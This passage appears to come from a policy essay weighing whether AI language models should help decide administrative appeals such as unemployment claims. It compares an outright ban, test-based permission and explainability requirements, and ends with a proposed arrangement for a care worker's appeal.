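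The point about fact-finding is persuasive where the outcome depends on whether a witness is telling the truth. It is weaker where the facts are agreed, and recent models reason about law well enough that the claim that AI will always differ in kind from human decision-makers needs stronger proof. Empathy can also distort a decision, as when judges in the war crimes experiment favoured the sympathetic defendant. The best reason for a ban is still that someone must answer for the decision, but a ban is hard to enforce. In the Quebec, South African and Indian cases, the parties became suspicious only because the citations were false, and a more careful official could have used AI without anyone finding out.

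A more permissive approach allows models where tests show that they work. Hasday (2025) frames the case for or against robot judges as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Smith, Howard and Edezhath propose a way to identify which parts of an adjudicator's work high-performing models could do without violating due process, according to their abstract (Legal Theory Blog, *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging*, 2026).

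For unemployment appeals, an agency might let a model calculate whether a claimant earned enough but leave the question of good cause to the referee. It could extend the model's role if tests on old appeals showed high coverage, a low noise baseline and decisions that followed legal merit. The main weakness of this approach is that good results on old appeals may not carry over to arguments nobody has made before, and people with unusual arguments have the most to gain from a hearing.

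Others, such as Pasquale and Malgieri, hold that due process requires an agency to identify grounds that people can understand for a decision against someone. Read strictly, this would exclude current language models, since researchers cannot fully explain how they reach a result, but a loose reading would let any fluent draft pass. The checklist design described earlier, in which a simple program applies the legal rule to the model's entries, would be a middle course. A claimant could see which entry led to the decision against her, and a referee could check that entry against her evidence and decide any argument that doesn't fit an entry.

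The safest arrangement today for the care worker's appeal combines parts of these proposals. The referee should decide whether she had good cause before he reads any draft, and the model can then help him find relevant passages and write up his reasons. An agency that wants the model to do more should first have to pass published tests. Under any of the proposals, the agency should save the exact input, the model version and every draft, because even a complete ban on AI decisions would be of little use to a claimant who could not find out that the agency had broken it.
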